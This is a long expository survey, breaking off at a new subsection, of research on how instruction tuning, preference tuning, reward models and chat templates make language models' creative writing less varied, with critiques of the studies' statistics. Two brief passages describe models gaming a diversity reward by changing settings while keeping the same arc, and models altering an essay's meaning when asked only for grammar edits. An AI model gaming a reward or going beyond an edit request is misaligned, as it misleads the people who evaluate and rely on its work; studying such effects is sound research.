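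People scored 15.82 on average. None of the models reached that score, even when Murthy and colleagues raised the temperature or gave each simulated person an age, a job and a hometown. Preference-tuned models scored about half a point lower than their counterparts, most of which had only instruction tuning. The difference is small compared with the human score, and all the models had only 7 billion parameters. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) had already linked preference tuning in Llama 2 models to less varied output.

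*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) makes a similar comparison for writing. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors on set topics, and three models did the same tasks using personas based on the participants' backgrounds. Every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of people writing without AI. Raising the temperature brought GPT-4o mini closer to human diversity, but at the highest setting about one word in seven was gibberish.

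*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better on most tests, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

### Many people using the same assistant

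Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested whether people who get an idea from a model but write the story themselves still produce similar stories. They had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

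Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness by 9.0%, where usefulness meant suitability for the audience and for publication. Access to one idea raised novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7%. Writers who had scored poorly on a short creativity test beforehand gained the most, while the highest scorers gained little.

The researchers then measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Stories by people without AI averaged about 90.0. Access to one AI idea added 0.87 points and access to five added 0.72. The human-only stories covered a range of only 8.1 points, so these increases equal about 11% and 9% of that range. Stories written with access to AI ideas were also about 5% more similar to those ideas than human-only stories were, which suggests that writers stayed close to the suggestions.

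Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Epitome* (2025) reports that AI-assisted stories were 9–11% more similar in a Chinese-language version with only 31 writers. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports no significant rise in similarity in a modified version with 97 stories. The estimates were −0.49 points for one idea and −0.36 for five, each with a standard error of about 0.5. With one idea, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between this result and the original. More varied AI suggestions may have prevented the effect, but 97 stories are too few to settle it.

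Across the wider literature, the effect is real but small. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people working with and without AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a random unassisted one about 59% of the time, versus 50% if AI had no effect. According to Dolan, the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transportation. It also appeared in comparisons of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, but few studies made such comparisons.

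How people use the assistant probably matters as much as whether they use it. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, some participants got AI suggestions for the metaphor itself, while others chose their own metaphor and got help only with a short explanation of it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others, so lower numbers mean more diversity.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI helped with explanations |
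|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more alike only when the AI suggested them, probably because the writers in the last column had already chosen theirs before the AI helped. But when the researchers compared the metaphors and explanations together, the texts in that group were also more alike than those written without AI. Help with wording therefore seems to leave people's ideas varied but make their prose more uniform.

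Using a model can also change what people argue. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Heavy users were also more likely to feel that the essay was not in their own voice. In a separate test on essays from 2021, models significantly changed the meaning even when asked only for grammar edits. Those changes went beyond the instruction, and if a model shifts everyone's meaning in the same direction, it also makes their essays more alike.

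People and models can sometimes increase variety together. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) describes networks of people, AI systems or both that wrote stories over successive rounds. The AI-only stories were the most diverse at first but became less diverse over time, and by the end the mixed network's stories were the most diverse. A single exchange of ideas, as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, may therefore not predict what happens when people keep responding to one another's work.

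### Recurring phrases, names and plots

Stories about different things can still sound alike when they share stylistic habits. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) studied these habits in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* by hiring 18 trained writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The resulting LAMP corpus contains 8,035 edits. Each paragraph answered a request based on a published piece of fiction or creative nonfiction, and the prompt told the model to be original and to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

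In an earlier, smaller study, eight writers described in their own words the faults they saw. The researchers merged the writers' 50 labels into seven categories, which the editors then used.

| Fault | What it means | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Clumsy or imprecise wording | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences or missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Stating what the reader already knows or can infer | 18% |
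| Cliché | Phrases or ideas worn out by overuse | 17% |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that conveys little | 17% for these three together |
| Lack of specificity and detail | General statements where a scene needs particulars | |
| Tense inconsistency | Unintended shifts between past and present | |

An invented example of redundant exposition is "Nobody had opened the hives since the funeral, a silent reminder of how much the family still missed her." An editor could end the sentence at "funeral", because the unopened hives already suggest that the family misses her.

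The three models had similar proportions of each fault, and the writers saw no significant difference in quality between them. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the paragraphs, and phrases such as "a sense of" were far more common than in the published originals. Clichés made up 17% of the edits, despite the instruction to avoid them. But the categories involve judgment. Two writers edited a phrase about numbers "glaring back" as a cliché, while a third deleted it as redundant exposition. The writers edited only model-written paragraphs, so the corpus can't show how many faults they would have found in the human ones.

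*Antislop* (2025) extends the evidence on vocabulary to 67 models. It lists the 120 words that each model overuses most compared with human writing. "Flickered" was on the list for 98.5% of the models, and some form of "voice barely a whisper" was among the most overused phrases for 68.7%.

Newer models still show this kind of repetition. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), some combination of the words "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper" appeared in 66.6% of about 20,000 stories by smaller models available in April 2026. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found less repetition in opening words. The most common opening accounted for 2.7–4.4% of a typical model's stories, though it reached 22% for one model. All 20 models tested used the most common Spanish phrase for turning the plot mid-story.

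Plots recur too. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes Rettberg and Wigers's study of 11,800 stories that one model wrote about different countries. Most followed the same plot, in which someone living in or returning to a small town settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organizing a community event. The paper also cites a study which found that expert prompts changed which conventions appeared but did not reliably make the plots seem more varied.

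There is little evidence about the newest large models beyond the developers' own remarks about stock phrases. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) collects users' complaints and praise about 2026 releases, but many are single posts that don't identify the exact model or include the prompt. The studies of newer models count names, openings and plots, so they don't show whether the faults that the LAMP editors corrected have become rarer.

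### When sameness matters

A user who asks for one story and gets a lighthouse keeper called Elias may be delighted, since they can't tell from the story how many others have been given the same character. A magazine editor who reads ten stories from the same models would expect six or seven of them to include some part of that setting. This repetition makes the tenth story worth less to the editor, even if it is as well written as the first.

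Writers have little reason to prevent their stories from becoming more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. Writers who learn that AI ideas improve their ratings have an incentive to use them more, which could make stories even more similar, according to the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*.

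In an invented example, a conventional poem is worth 0.05 more to the user than an unusual one, but each of 1,000 readers loses 0.0001 because they have read so many like it. The readers lose 0.1 in total, twice what the user gains, yet a model that considers only the user should still write the conventional poem. Some researchers expect larger social costs. *AI may be making us think and write more alike* (Grimmett) describes an opinion paper in which computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California argue that uniform writing and thinking could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt. Their argument concerns the future, and the small average effect in people's work so far doesn't establish it.

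Repetition does hurt a single user who wants alternatives. If an assistant suggests three metaphors and all of them are about rivers, a user who doesn't want a river metaphor has nothing to choose from. A novelist who uses the same assistant for every chapter may also notice the same gestures or phrases recurring.

For many requests, though, the user wants the conventional version. An original structure would only make the elevator notice harder to use. A job applicant may want a cover letter that follows the usual order and is original only in the experience it describes. Even among the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, 23.6% involved explaining a concept. If a thousand people ask why the sea has tides, the answers should all mention the moon, though they can use different examples.

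## Does the training signal make the writing predictable?

About four in five answers from 15 models by three companies compared time to a river, which suggests that the companies' methods have something in common. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the cause is post-training, which concentrates a model's output on answers the base model already favored, an effect known as mode collapse. They tested Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers published a version from each training stage. On a scale where 100% is the greatest possible diversity, the base model scored 22.5% and the version after DPO scored 5.3%.

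The cause of that drop is unclear, because by the end of DPO a model has learned from example answers, ranked pairs and a fixed chat format, and any of these could have narrowed its writing.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues' explanation begins with the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Raters with these habits would choose a familiar sea poem over an unfamiliar one of equal quality, which is typicality bias. The researchers use a text's log probability under the base model as a measure of how typical it is. Leaving out a noise term that cancels, they write the learned reward as

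r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

where r_true is the quality that raters should be judging and α is the strength of the bias. The ideal solution for preference tuning multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β). The bias therefore contributes a factor of exp(α log π_ref/β), which equals π_ref^(α/β), and the solution becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

If α is zero, the exponent is 1 and two equally good texts keep their original probability ratio. If α is positive, the ratio shifts further toward the text that was already more probable. The effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature, except that it acts on whole texts and the user can't switch it off.

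Suppose a base model ends a story with a reconciliation 60% of the time and with a departure 40% of the time, and the endings are equally good. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. The odds in favor of the reconciliation rise from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, so the tuned model writes it 94% of the time. With β = 1, the exponent is 1.57, and the tuned model writes the reconciliation about 65% of the time.

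The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical answer, meaning the one with the higher probability under a base model, was also rated more helpful. It tended to be. The estimated α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. With an α of 0.57, an answer that is more typical by one standard deviation has about a 59% chance of getting the better rating. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower values, 0.46 and 0.49.

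In a broader check, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. The pattern isn't limited to human raters, because GPT-4 had chosen the preferred answers in one of the four datasets, and they had the higher probability in 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs there. Base models learn from a lot of competent prose, so they may give a well-written answer a higher probability because it is well written, and the pattern may therefore not be a bias.

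### Does this apply to real training?

Answers rated equally correct can still differ in clarity, completeness and organization, and any of these could make an answer both more probable and more helpful. HelpSteer covers general requests to an assistant, so its raters may have valued familiarity more than readers of poems would.

A larger problem is that the derivation uses the log probability of a whole text, while the researchers estimated α from the average log probability per token. For an ending of 200 tokens, the average is the total divided by 200, so α for the whole text should be about 0.003. The exponent then falls from 6.7 to 1.03, and the split between the two endings changes only from 60–40 to about 60.3–39.7.

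The per-token bias could still make writing more conventional. Suppose half of a base model's stories are conventional and half are odd, and the conventional ones have half a nat less surprisal per token, a gap smaller than one standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs. The bias then gives the conventional stories 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.285 extra points, and with β = 0.1 their share rises from 50% to about 95%. The estimate is therefore much better support for a shift from odd stories to conventional ones than for a shift between two particular endings.

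The derivation also assumes that training reaches the ideal solution, and that the model used to measure typicality is the same one that training starts from. Preference tuning usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, whose most likely answers may differ from the base model's. The preference data also may not reflect anyone's taste. For one large group of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the developers assumed that the bigger model's answer was better. A preference for typical text could enter those pairs only through the models that generated the answers.

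Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stage also had no KL penalty, so β was effectively zero and the formula doesn't apply. Without that penalty, a model could lose variety even if the raters were unbiased. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes the model toward less variety, and that a KL penalty only opposes this push. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome, so the reward for a poem shrinks as the poem becomes more common. Ideally, the model would then write each poem with a probability proportional to its score, so two sea poems that score 8.0 and 7.9 would appear almost equally often.

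If raters do share a bias, collecting more ratings won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, because the reward accurately reflects what the raters chose.

### Can reward models recognize good writing?

Even if raters value originality, a reward model may fail to learn that from their choices. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to requests in 51 categories, including poems, slogans and fantasy stories. A filter removed answers with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 3 for creative work fit to publish and 2 for competent but predictable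 work.

The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which answer was better and the scores differed by at least one point. They also rejected pairs with large differences in length. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese. The length matching was still loose, since the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the others.

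They tested four reward models that output only a score, three that write out their reasoning first, and 14 general language models used as judges without special training. The table shows how often each group picked the annotators' choice. The lowest and highest figures are each for one model in one language.

| Type of scorer | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output only a score | 52.7% | 46.8% | 62.6% |
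| General models as judges | 53.9% | 42.0% | 68.7% |
| Reward models that reason first | about 65% | 50.3% | 81.8% |

Ying and colleagues present 81.8% as the accuracy of reward models that reason before judging, but only one model reached it, and only in English. Another model of that type scored 50.3% in Chinese. Reasoning didn't reliably help the general judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7%. The best reward model's score may be due as much to its training data as to its reasoning.

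The averages for the other groups also need care. Two score-only models have the same English average and identical English results in seven of the eight genres. This is probably a copying error, but removing one of them would barely change the group's average. A third scored 62.6% on the English pairs, far above what guessing would produce over 1,200 pairs. Ying and colleagues emphasize that one model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry while another scored 81.8%. These percentages match 2 and 9 correct out of 11, and a model guessing at random on 11 pairs would score at least that far from 50% about 6.5% of the time.

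Two reward models with the same near-chance accuracy can have very different effects on the writing of models trained on them. Suppose the better text is the conventional one in half of all pairs. A reward model that gives every text the same score can only pick at random, so it is right half the time. One that always gives the conventional text an extra point is also right half the time. Training on the first doesn't change the balance between conventional and unusual writing, but training on the second, with β = 0.1, multiplies the odds of conventional writing by about 22,000.

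The benchmark therefore suggests that many reward models would fail to reward originality, but it can't show that they make writing predictable. Such models might simply not counter other pressures towards predictable writing. That failure isn't inevitable, since training with Liao and colleagues' writing reward model raised a model judge's ratings of quality.

### At which stage does diversity fall?

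In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) instead compared versions of the same model from before and after each stage of training. They used OLMo and OLMo 2, two 7-billion-parameter predecessors of Olmo 3, and chose 53 story prompts from Reddit, each with at least 50 human responses. Each version wrote 50 stories per prompt, and each story began with the first 20 tokens of a different human response. These openings kept the base models on task, but they also added some variety.

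One of their measures, the Vendi Score, estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. A set of fifty stories would score 1 if they were identical and 50 if they were completely unrelated. Another measure, recall, is the share of human stories that fall within the range of the model's stories when an embedding model maps them all. Both instruction tuning and DPO reduced diversity, and recall fell much more at DPO than at instruction tuning. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, had little effect.

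Peeperkorn and colleagues also compared five base models with their final tuned versions and found that all five had lost diversity. Llama 3.1 8B lost the least, which fits Sui's finding that tuning barely changed its surprisal ratio. All these models were small, and no human readers judged how varied the stories were.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on other open-ended requests, using a diversity measure based on how surprising each new answer is after the earlier ones. Diversity fell significantly at every stage, including the last, as the researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan. The two studies don't necessarily conflict about the last stage, because a statistically significant fall can still be small.

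The answer may also depend on the kind of diversity. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of each training stage on a series of models trained in a controlled setup. They measured diversity in next-token predictions separately from diversity across finished texts. A model could give "grey" and "pale" similar probabilities at every step and still produce the same story each time. It could also produce ten different stories when only the first word is uncertain, if the rest of the story depends on that word. EleutherAI, the research group that published the work, reports that instruction tuning and reward-based tuning affect the two kinds of diversity differently.

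Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the largest drop in output diversity doesn't always come at the same stage of post-training. They compared three lines of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model. Think learns to reason in writing before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They took 16 answers to each request and removed Think's reasoning before comparing them. The table shows the average change in diversity over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

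| Line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity that Think still had, and over a third of what Instruct had. A small drop at DPO may therefore mean only that instruction tuning had already caused most of the loss, which makes it hard to attribute the pattern in OLMo and OLMo 2 to DPO in general.

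Think and Instruct wrote less diverse stories than the base model, but a model judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. Sixteen stories by the base model were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for either Think or Instruct. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all the base model's diversity, but the judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time. Think used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model, even though its stories were more alike in meaning. A user who asked Think for several stories could therefore get different wording each time but much the same story.

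RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty doesn't necessarily destroy variety. But its training didn't reward good stories, so it can't show what would happen if a developer rewarded them.

### Narrow examples

Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the instruction data reduced Think's diversity. Two models wrote all of Think's example answers, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct was trained from the instruction-tuned version of Think, and this further tuning on broader data restored about 40% of the lost diversity on the typical task. However, the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether the answers include written reasoning, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

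Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested the role of the data more directly. They treat writing as two choices: z, which covers content such as the subject, setting and type of story, and y, the text itself. The probability of a text is then

P(y) = ∫ R(z) Q(y|z) dz,

where R describes how often a model chooses each kind of content and Q describes how it writes once it has chosen. Developers use instruction tuning mainly to improve Q, but the examples change R as well. If most of the example stories take place in villages, the model learns to set stories in villages while it learns to answer requests.

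If this is right, a model that learns the examples more thoroughly should write less varied stories. Springer and colleagues found this when they varied training length and other settings, and adding more examples also reduced diversity. Among published Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones, perhaps because they fit the examples more closely.

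The researchers then tried to protect R. During base training, they put a short description of the content before each document, such as its topic and the people in it. The instruction-tuning examples included similar descriptions, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. It could therefore learn how to write an answer from a description without learning which descriptions were most common in the examples. For a new request, it first generated a description and then wrote the answer.

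Models trained this way lost as little as one-sixth as much diversity as models with ordinary instruction tuning. At 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the tuned model and the base model. This is strong evidence that instruction data can cause the loss, because protecting the choice of content prevented most of it. But the method also changed base training, the models were small, and a language model labeled the stories' content, so the effect may differ in larger models or when readers judge the stories.

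Instruction tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's range of answers, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares that range with the range in the target data and finds that some models are too varied. If 80% of the people in a dataset compare time to a river and the model does so only 30% of the time, tuning on that dataset should make the model use the river more often. If the percentages were reversed, tuning should make its answers more varied. The paper concludes that whether tuning narrows or widens the range depends on the model and the dataset, which also fits Instruct's partial recovery.

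### The chat format

Developers usually train chat models on requests and answers in a fixed template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this template triggers repetitive writing. Five tuned models received the same requests with and without the template, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions.

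Requests without the chat template produced more diversity in 41 of 45 comparisons, including all 15 that involved stories. In one example, the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times. With the template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science, while without it they also covered sports, health and politics. Raising the temperature increased diversity less when the template was present. Peeperkorn and colleagues also found that the chat template reduced the diversity of stories from tuned models.

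A model without its usual template may behave more like a base model, and some of the added variety may come from answers that ignore the request. Yun and colleagues checked this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same instruction data with and without the template. The table shows each version's diversity on two sets of story prompts and its score on IFEval, the test of checkable constraints.

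| Training format | Format in use | WritingPrompts diversity | ROCStory diversity | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.425 | 0.365 | 30.9% |
| Template | Bare request | 0.551 | 0.474 | 16.5% |
| Bare request | Bare request | 0.526 | 0.398 | 31.4% |

Removing the template only when generating text raised diversity but nearly halved the IFEval score. Training without the template avoided that drop. It kept about 80% of the gain in diversity on WritingPrompts but only about 30% on ROCStory. The template therefore seems to cause some of the repetition, with the amount depending on the task.

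Karouzos and colleagues also stopped Think from writing out its reasoning before it answered. Stories became slightly more varied, but this didn't restore diversity overall, so Think's narrow range of answers doesn't depend mainly on the reasoning step.

### What developers choose to improve

Companies also decide how much effort to spend on writing. At a developer town hall on January 26, 2026, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read". According to TechRadar, Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up", and said he hoped later GPT-5 versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports him saying that OpenAI had prioritized coding and reasoning. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed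 up” by OpenAI* (2026) describes this as a deliberate tradeoff.

These remarks are good evidence that commercial priorities can affect writing, but the complaint was about readability, and prose can be hard to read without being predictable. The reports also don't identify a training stage or dataset that caused the problem.

They also leave open whether training for code and reasoning damaged the writing or merely took resources away from it. The RL-Zero results fit the second explanation better, since a model judge rated those models' stories about as highly as the base model's. The version trained on code kept 88% of the base model's diversity across all tasks, compared with 99% for the version trained to follow instructions. But a 7-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to GPT-5.2, whose training was probably much longer and more varied.

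### Intervention and correlation

The evidence is strongest for the chat template and the instruction data, because researchers changed them and measured the result. Yun and colleagues changed only the format of the request, so the template must have caused the difference in that experiment. Springer and colleagues changed both the number of examples and what the model could learn from them.

Comparisons between training stages show that a whole stage changed a model, but they can't separate the effect of the method from that of its data. The evidence on broad or narrow data in Olmo 3 is therefore correlational. WritingPreferenceBench didn't train a model to write, so any effect of those reward models on writing is inferred.

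The evidence for typicality bias is also correlational, since it links a text's probability to its ratings. Zhang and colleagues' prompting method, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, recovers some of the lost variety, but it could work whatever caused the loss. A direct test would be to estimate the typicality term, subtract it from the reward and retrain the model. If variety returned without a loss of quality, that would be much stronger evidence. *Verbalized Sampling* leaves correcting reward models to future work.

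## Could the loss come from how writing is measured?

Every experiment that links repetitive writing to instruction data, chat templates or preference tuning relies on a measure of how different two texts are. Researchers usually use a program to measure this, because reading 50 stories for each of several hundred requests is impractical. If the program measures the wrong differences, post-training may have reduced variety by more or less than the results indicate.

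### Nonsense counts as variety

Suppose a base model responds to ten requests for a sea poem with a few poems, a worksheet, a forum complaint and a line that repeats until the program stops it. These texts have little in common, so they get a high diversity score. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that noisy or irrelevant text can raise semantic diversity, and recommends that texts meet a basic quality standard before their diversity is measured.

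Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built that standard into the measure. In its simplest form, their effective semantic diversity is

number of distinct usable texts / number of texts sampled.

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write ten poems about the sea. The base model's poems are all different, but only four are usable. The tuned model produces six distinct poems, of which five are usable. The base model leads ten to six on distinct poems, but the tuned model leads 0.5 to 0.4 on effective diversity. The tuned model also gives a user one more usable poem to choose from.

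Shypula and colleagues first applied the measure to short programs, because a computer can check whether a program runs and whether two programs give different results. Preference-tuned models produced more distinct working programs than base or instruction-tuned models did. Their working programs included more repetition than those of the instruction-tuned models, but they produced enough additional working programs to more than offset it.

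Stories have no such test, so GPT-4.1-mini served as the model judge. For two stories a and b, the effective distance is

V(a) · V(b) · (1 − Sim(a, b)),

where V is the judge's rating of quality and Sim its rating of how much the stories overlap in concept and theme, both from 0 to 1. Two mediocre stories with V = 0.5 and a similarity of only 0.3 get 0.175. Two good stories with V = 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 get 0.162, almost as much. Quality enters the formula twice, so a model can offset a lot of repetition by writing better.

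Shypula and colleagues tested models on 100 story prompts and reported that preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than both base and instruction-tuned models. The individual scores in their appendix support only part of this. The table shows those scores averaged over four Llama base models and the Tulu versions built from them, for prompts without sample answers. All three measures run from 0 to 100.

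| Version | Quality | Plain diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 70 | 9.9 |
| After instruction tuning | 64 | 59 | 18.3 |
| After DPO | 81 | 40 | 16.2 |

The ranking of base and tuned models does flip, as in the ten-poem example. Across all three prompt styles, the instruction-tuned Tulu models beat their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons. But DPO beat instruction tuning in only six of 12, and both averaged 16.9. The paper's summary nevertheless reports a large advantage for DPO with a p-value of 0.001, which can't come from these scores. In the appendix, Meta's own chat versions of the same base models had lower effective diversity than the base models in 10 of 12 comparisons.

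For fiction, some tuned models give users more usable variety than their base models do, but it isn't clear that preference tuning adds any beyond what instruction tuning adds. Plain diversity fell from 59 to 40 between two tuned versions, so the loss probably doesn't come only from removing a base model's nonsense.

### One full answer instead of five partial ones

A tuned model can also look repetitive because each of its answers contains more. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that tuned models filter out unhelpful material and combine what a base model spreads over many answers. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on two sets of open questions, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?"

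On the general questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question was 0.11 for the base model and 0.34 for the chat model. The chat model's answers were also 3.7 times as long. When a base answer contained information missing from the chat answer, GPT-4 tended to rate the base answer as unhelpful. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the base model mostly took one side, while the chat model much more often presented both. A single answer from the chat model therefore gives a user more views, but asking it the same question five times produces much the same answer each time.

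Lake and colleagues also showed that a base model could imitate the chat model without further training if its prompt contained sample answers and a short summary of the answer to imitate. The closest of five attempts had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, about the same as the average overlap between two chat answers. This suggests that the base model could already produce answers like the chat model's, though comparing the best of five attempts with an average favors that conclusion.

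The argument fits requests for lists better than requests for stories. A model asked for podcast names can put ten in one answer, and a measure that compares whole answers would penalize the model for giving the same good list twice. A story can't combine alternatives this way. If a base model sometimes ends a story with a reconciliation and sometimes with a departure, and the tuned model always writes the reconciliation, the departure ending has been lost. Lake and colleagues did not test fiction.

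Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of Olmo 3's lost diversity came from removing errors. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity among all 16 answers to a request and then among only the correct ones. IFEval is the closest of these tasks to a writing assistant's work, since its requests set checkable constraints on the text. On IFEval, 83% of the drop remained among correct answers, so most of the loss did not come from removing errors. The share that remained was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one coding test and less than 10% on another. Repeating the calculation for stories would require first deciding which stories are correct.

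### Different words, same story

Some measures have the opposite problem and miss repetition. On one set of story prompts, Olmo 3's Think model scored 0.80 for variety in words and phrases, against 0.23 for its base model, even though the Think model's stories were more alike in meaning. Shypula and colleagues also found that tuned models used more varied wording in fiction.

Measures of meaning can miss repetition too. Suppose a model writes 20 stories set in 20 different places, from a fishing village to a space station, and 18 of them move from loss to consolation. An embedding model might rate the stories as very different because of their settings, even though about 81% of pairs share an emotional arc.

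*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, looked for this kind of repetition by tracking each story's emotional arc and type of opening. Both became less varied even when developers used post-training methods designed to preserve diversity. One such method, from *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), gives weight during training to how much an answer differs from others. If a program measures that difference by wording or embeddings, a model can score well by changing the setting and keeping the arc. The workshop paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the preference data implicitly favor certain patterns, and that the model exploits this bias and training then amplifies it.

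In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined variation within individual stories. They cut off human stories partway through and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. For each continuation, they measured how far the meaning moved from one sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their average. Jumps of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give a score of about 0.87, while four jumps of 2 cover the same distance and give zero. A low score means the story moves at an even pace, without lingering or turning sharply.

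The human endings of the *New Yorker* stories scored 0.105 on average. The base model's endings scored 8% lower and the instruction-tuned version's 15% lower, and scores kept falling at later stages. Tuned versions also wrote fewer sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity, and more neutral ones. The difference in style between the three sources was more than 90% smaller in the final version's endings than in the human ones. Such a model may continue a literary draft and a first attempt from a hobby website in much the same prose.

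These measurements also have weaknesses. The base model received only the story, while the tuned versions received an instruction in a chat template, so the first drop combines the effects of training and prompting. An incoherent continuation could also have an uneven pace, which would make the base model look better than it is. Neither problem explains the later declines, because all the tuned versions used the same kind of prompt and were presumably coherent. But an even pace isn't necessarily a fault, and Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they noticed it.

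### Does training give judges a taste for predictable writing?

Model judges set the quality standard used to measure effective diversity, and they also produced results such as the 97% preference for tuned Olmo 3 stories over the base model's. If a judge scores predictable writing higher than unusual writing, a loss of variety would look like a gain in quality.

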